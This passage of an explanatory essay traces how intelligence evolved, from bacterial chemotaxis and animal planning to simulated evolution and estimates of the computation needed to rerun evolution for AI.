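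The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning several corkscrew-shaped filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When one or more reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, ending up facing in a nearly random direction. The cell tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so it can move towards food even though it can't steer.

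The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to reliably compare the food concentration at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them. After mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, but for a while the cells swam smoothly, as if approaching food. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled constantly.

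The chemistry works in three steps:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind the attractant. An empty receptor keeps an enzyme called CheA active, and a full one makes it less active.
2. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them reverse. More attractant therefore means less CheA activity and a longer run.
3. A slower enzyme keeps adding methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. Another enzyme removes them, and works faster when CheA is active. Over several seconds, the two bring CheA back to its usual level.

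The methyl groups serve as the memory because their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while receptor binding reflects the concentration now. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found in 1986 that the cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before it.

If m is the number of methyl groups, A is CheA's activity and A₀ is its usual level, a simple model of the third step is

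dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

so m is a running total of past error, as in the PI thermostat. It stops changing only when A = A₀, whatever the concentration. The cell therefore returns to its normal rate of tumbling in both weak and strong solutions, and can respond to a further change in either. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified this as integral feedback in 2000.

Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.3 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs brings it 6 micrometres closer in 2.3 seconds, so it drifts towards the food at about 2.6 micrometres per second.

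This bacterium has some memory and a set point, though the set point is a level of enzyme activity, not an amount of food. It doesn't predict anything. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food. A rat that has learned to dislike its food pellets can work less for them, but nothing in the bacterium's circuit connects swimming with how useful the chemical is to it.

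### Steering and reinforcement

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. When the concentration of an attractive chemical falls, the worm makes more sharp turns, much as the bacterium tumbles. Yuichi Iino and Kazushi Yoshida reported in 2009 that it also curves gradually towards higher concentrations. Its head swings from side to side as it crawls, which lets it sample both sides of its path.

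Worms normally approach salt, but after a few hours in salt without food they avoid it. Experience has changed a rule like "go towards salt" into "go towards salt unless it came with hunger", and the worm can follow the new rule without predicting what it will find.

Max Bennett's *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023) arranges such abilities in a sequence. The first animals with left and right sides could steer, early vertebrates added learning by trial and error, and early mammals added the ability to simulate actions before taking them.

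There is good evidence that vertebrates learn roughly as the agent in the corridor did. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which at first fired when juice arrived unexpectedly, but fired at a signal instead once it reliably came before the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons paused their firing when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this pattern matches the error in temporal-difference learning. Lampreys, jawless fish whose line separated from ours around 500 million years ago, have dopamine neurons and the same basic circuit for selecting actions, so both are probably at least that old.

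The sequence is less orderly than Bennett suggests. Fruit flies also use dopamine neurons to learn from reward, so this ability either predates vertebrates or evolved more than once.

### Maps and plans in animals

An animal can navigate well without a map. The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders far in search of food, then runs straight home. If someone moves it from the food to another place, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then searches for the nest where it ends up. It keeps a running total of its movements, partly by something like counting steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to the legs of ants that were about to go home, and the ants' longer strides carried them too far.

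Honeybees may do more. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees as they left a feeder, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew as if nobody had moved them. After some searching, they flew directly to the hive or to the feeder, sometimes from places where they couldn't see either. Menzel's team inferred that the bees had a map-like memory. Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner answered in 2011 with a simulated insect that produced similar flights from stored directions and remembered views, without combining them into a map.

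The most surprising evidence comes from jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. In a 2016 study, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species. Each spider began on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one with prey. Water surrounded the tower's platform, and the only dry routes were two roundabout walkways, one to each box. The spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and sometimes had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. Every species chose the walkway to the prey significantly more often than the other.

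A reflex that responds only to visible prey couldn't do this. But the spider may not compare the two routes as a planner would. Earlier work found that the jumping spider *Portia* scans the possible routes before setting out, and that its gaze tends to follow unbroken paths. A scanning rule that leaves the spider with one place to head for, plus a memory of that place, might be enough.

Researchers can look for a rat's plan in its brain activity. Neurons in the hippocampus, deep in the brain, fire when the rat is in particular places, so their activity shows which place the brain is representing. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) let rats search an arena with 36 places where food could appear. Before a rat set off for the place that reliably had food that day, the neurons often fired in a rapid sequence that traced the path it was about to take. The rat could produce such a sequence from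 new starting points, which a stored chain of movements would not explain.

These sequences don't always represent future paths. In a task used by Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021), the sequences mostly represented places the rat had already visited, and didn't predict its next choice. Rats in a version of the two-step task planned less when Kevin Miller and colleagues (2017) silenced part of the hippocampus, which is some evidence that it matters for planning as well as for memory. Together with Tolman's maze and the devaluation experiments, this evidence makes a strong case that some mammals use world models, although no single experiment settles the question.

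Birds show similar abilities. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) taught western scrub-jays that they would wake up in one of two rooms, only one of which had breakfast. When the birds unexpectedly received nuts to hide in the evening, they stored more in the room where they had gone hungry. They adjusted to a shortage they had only just learned about, unlike a squirrel burying its first nuts on a bare floor.

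Johan Lind questioned several studies of this kind in 2018. He simulated a learner that stores only values for responses and situations, and gave it tasks used to test planning in apes and ravens. It chose tools for later use much as the animals had, because the tools had acquired value from earlier rewards. This means that preparing for the future is weak evidence of picturing it, though the simulation doesn't prove that the animals learned this way.

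### How new circuits build on old ones

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed how a nervous system made of feedback loops could evolve into a human brain. He starts with the control loops that the earliest animals probably had, then follows the lineage that led to primates, adding distinctions where evidence from anatomy, genes and development suggests that a circuit became more specialised. He described this method in 2019 as phylogenetic refinement.

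An early animal needed to control whether it stayed to feed or moved on to look for better food. Later circuits refined this control by letting its descendants approach particular objects and avoid others. In primates, different regions of the cortex guide reaching, grasping and looking. In Cisek's view, these regions prepare several possible actions at once, and the actions compete while the animal is still collecting information about which is best.

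Like Brooks, Cisek does without a central model. But Brooks's robots kept their old layers unchanged, whereas evolution alters old parts as it adds new ones, so a human brain is not a lizard's brain with extra layers on top.

Cisek and John Kalaska reported supporting evidence in 2005. Monkeys saw two targets and waited for a cue telling them which to reach for. While they waited, neurons associated with both movements were active. After the cue, one group became quiet. But when Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller (2018) examined individual trials of a similar task, the activity usually looked like a plan for one movement at a time. Averaging over many trials can make alternating plans look simultaneous.

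A larger dispute is over how much of intelligence this account can explain. Giovanni Pezzulo and Cisek suggested in 2016 that the brain can apply feedback control to predicted situations as well as present ones. An animal could then act now to make a better action possible later. Planning would be an elaboration of older feedback loops, but the resulting system would no longer be reactive. Most of the evidence, however, is about movement and foraging. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that people differ from all other animals in their ability to reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy. Kirsh also thinks full-blooded concepts appear only some way up the evolutionary ladder, in chimpanzees but not in praying mantises.

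### What second chances allow

Richens and colleagues use their theorem about general agents to suggest why evolution would favour prediction, even though bacteria do so well without it. If an animal had to succeed at enough simple either-or tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, it would have to contain a world model. They suggest that this could account for abilities that other theories attribute to uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life.

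The bacterium, by contrast, loses about a second when it runs in the wrong direction, so it can try directions at random and keep the good ones.

However, a species can have many attempts even when each animal has only one. If the same danger recurs for thousands of generations, selection can produce a reflex for it, as it has with freezing when a shadow passes overhead. Prediction helps most when the situation is new to both the species and the animal, such as the layout of a particular patch of ground. In addition, the theorem applies to agents that can pursue a large set of goals, and a small animal may need only a few. The suggestion is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened this way.

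A simulation by Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver (2020) suggests that planning is more useful to animals on some kinds of land than in water. Simulated prey crossed an area with a predator in it, using either habits or planning. When the prey could see only a short way, as in water, planning helped little because there was no time to use a plan. It helped most on land that mixed open ground with patches of cover, where the prey could see the predator from a distance and choose when to hide. MacIver's group had already argued that vertebrates began to see much farther shortly before they moved onto land.

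### Does a long time mean a hard problem?

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks argues that reasoning is fairly simple once an organism can sense, move and survive, because those abilities took far longer to evolve. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1988 and called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

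Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends part of this. He thinks age matters only when an ability has also been under strong selection. Communication is old, for example, but until recently selection did little to improve it, because communicating well is of little use when others communicate badly. Computers exchange information far faster than people do. Vision and movement are old and important for survival, so evolution has had the time and pressure to make them very good.

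One objection is that reasoning may not be a separate ability. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, accepts that reasoning is recent but suggests that it may depend on everything animal brains could already do. If so, its short history is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build without those earlier abilities. Brooks could reply that this is why he started with insects. But evolution took the last step quickly only once it had primates, and Brooks had no machine equivalent to a primate.

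A second objection is statistical. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson. Somebody must open five locks by trial and error, one after another, and on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear about the attempt only if all five open within one hour. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but the three hard ones take about a quarter of an hour each.

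This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average has a small chance of opening in any given minute, and that chance is nearly the same throughout the hour. A lock that takes a million years has a far smaller chance, but that chance is also nearly constant over the hour. Among attempts that succeed within the hour, the two locks therefore have nearly the same distribution of opening times. We are in a similar position, because we could only observe a planet on which every necessary step had succeeded before the planet became uninhabitable. Even if reasoning was an extremely unlikely step, it could still have happened quickly here.

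The same model gives Brooks some support. Hard steps tend to be spread across the whole habitable period, so several are unlikely to have occurred within a short interval. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, though one may be enough to defeat the argument.

The total number of hard steps also has a limit. If evolution needs n hard steps and completes them all within the habitable period, the chance that it completes them by the time a fraction f of the period has passed is fⁿ. People appeared when about four fifths of the Earth's habitable period had passed. The chance of finishing by then is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, with seven steps and about 1 per cent with 20.

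The evolution of intelligent life may have involved no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), the geomicrobiologist Dan Mills and colleagues propose that the major transitions happened once the environment became suitable, for example once the air contained enough oxygen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Mills said these transitions may not have been unlikely in the time available. If he is right, animals took a long time to appear partly because of the chemistry of the atmosphere, and the delay is again poor evidence of how difficult sensing and acting are.

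### What our own existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is a bias in the evidence. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth can't straightforwardly show that it evolves easily.

The right inference depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in those rooms after heads but had only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.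 Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for tails, by 100 to 1, because tails creates more people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Many people find it hard to accept that this holds almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence isn't evidence either way, so we have to rely on other evidence.

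The best evidence of that kind comes from outside the human line. Our last common ancestor with octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools separately from us. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed to ask the question even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to flexible behaviour without extraordinary luck.

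However, the common ancestor may already have had an unlikely adaptation that made all these brains possible. Shulman and Bostrom treat the nervous system as having evolved only once, though some biologists now think comb jellies evolved theirs separately. Human-like intelligence has evolved only once, but this may be because the first species to develop it prevents others from doing so.

Perhaps most early designs for a nervous system work well at first but can't develop into a human-level mind. The first design to appear would occupy the available niches, so on most planets animals would never become much more intelligent than insects. Engineers who improve reactive systems step by step could get stuck in the same way, but unlike evolution, they can abandon a design and start again.

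### Evolution inside a computer

In 1994 Karl Sims published the best-known attempt to evolve animals in simulation. His creatures were made of blocks joined by hinges, and a genome described both the body and the circuit that connected its sensors to its muscles. In a typical run, he tested 300 creatures on a task such as swimming, kept the best fifth, and filled the next generation with varied copies and crosses of them. Within about 100 generations, some creatures paddled and others swam like snakes. Some evolved to turn towards a light wherever it moved, without learning anything in their lifetimes.

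When Sims selected creatures for walking speed, tall ones at first scored well by falling over, so he had to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed. Like the kitchen robot that locks the door, the tall creatures met a simple measure of success without having the ability he wanted.

Randall Beer used simulated evolution to study what he calls minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions psychologists care about. In one task, an agent with seven distance sensors and a network of 14 simulated neurons slides from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The best agent moved under each object, scanned it by sliding back and forth, and then either stayed or moved away. Other agents that Beer's group evolved could catch two objects in turn, which required them to remember where the second had been after losing sight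 of it. Evolution can therefore give a reactive agent working memory without a designer specifying how.

Evolving more complex behaviour in virtual creatures has been difficult. When Dan Lessin, Donald Fussell and Risto Miikkulainen reviewed the field in 2013, they judged that the creatures' behaviour had become no more complex than following a light since Sims's work. They evolved creatures that could also attack or flee, but only by specifying simpler skills to evolve first and their order, so people had again decided what counted as progress.

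Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) tested how much such intermediate rewards matter in Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs. They rewarded programs with extra running time for performing logical operations. The most complicated operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only the most complicated one was.

Research on open-ended evolution tries to remove the fixed target. In Tom Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, programs competed to copy themselves, and parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions. After a burst of such inventions, new ones became rarer, and most later systems have followed the same pattern. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, produces new obstacle courses along with the walkers that cross them, so the walkers keep facing new challenges. Learning on other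 courses first let some walkers solve courses that direct training alone could not. But every course was a variation on walking over rough ground, so POET produced only better walkers.

Since 2025 the most productive systems have used language models to propose the variations. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a model rewrites programs and the system keeps those that score well on an automatic test. It has found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent modifies its own program and adds the working versions to an archive. The agent's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolves programs that compete for control of a simulated computer. Over many rounds the programs became better at beating opponents they had not faced before, although separate runs increasingly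 arrived at the same strategy.

These systems start with a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they don't repeat the evolution from reflexes to intelligence. Experiments that do start with reflexes have produced steering, memory and simple learning, which is roughly what worms can do. Nobody has reported one that went on to produce general intelligence.

### The cost of running it again

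These experiments may have been too small. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They allow for 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, mostly in insects. Simulating a neuron with a very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to perform about 10³⁷ operations per second. With the most detailed models, it would have to perform about 10⁴⁴.

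In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate with different assumptions. Her "evolution anchor" is the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons, according to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a tiny worm, and multiplied 10²¹ worms by 10⁴ operations per second each and by 10¹⁶ seconds to get 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this hypothesis a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast.

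| Process | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain's learning up to the age of 30 (Erdil) | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| The largest AI training run in Epoch AI's published summary, Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with 10²⁵ simple neurons for a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times the computing used in Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in about 20 years. But much of the growth has come from increased spending, which can't keep rising at the same pace indefinitely.

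The estimates could be far too low because they cover only brains, and a simulation also needs bodies and a world. If the self-sampling assumption is right and intelligence is a rare accident, getting one success would also require simulating many planets.

Estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution could be far too high. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer could avoid this waste and test simulated animals on tasks chosen to reward intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows how to estimate them.

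Erdil points out that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to describe, or 250,000 times as much. The genome is too small to specify each connection, but it can specify a general layout, some instincts and rules for learning, and the brain acquires the rest from experience. On this view, the enormous amount of computing evolution required went into finding a good learner. Training that learner for one lifetime takes less computing than the largest AI systems already use, so an engineer who found an equally good design by other means would not have to rerun evolution.
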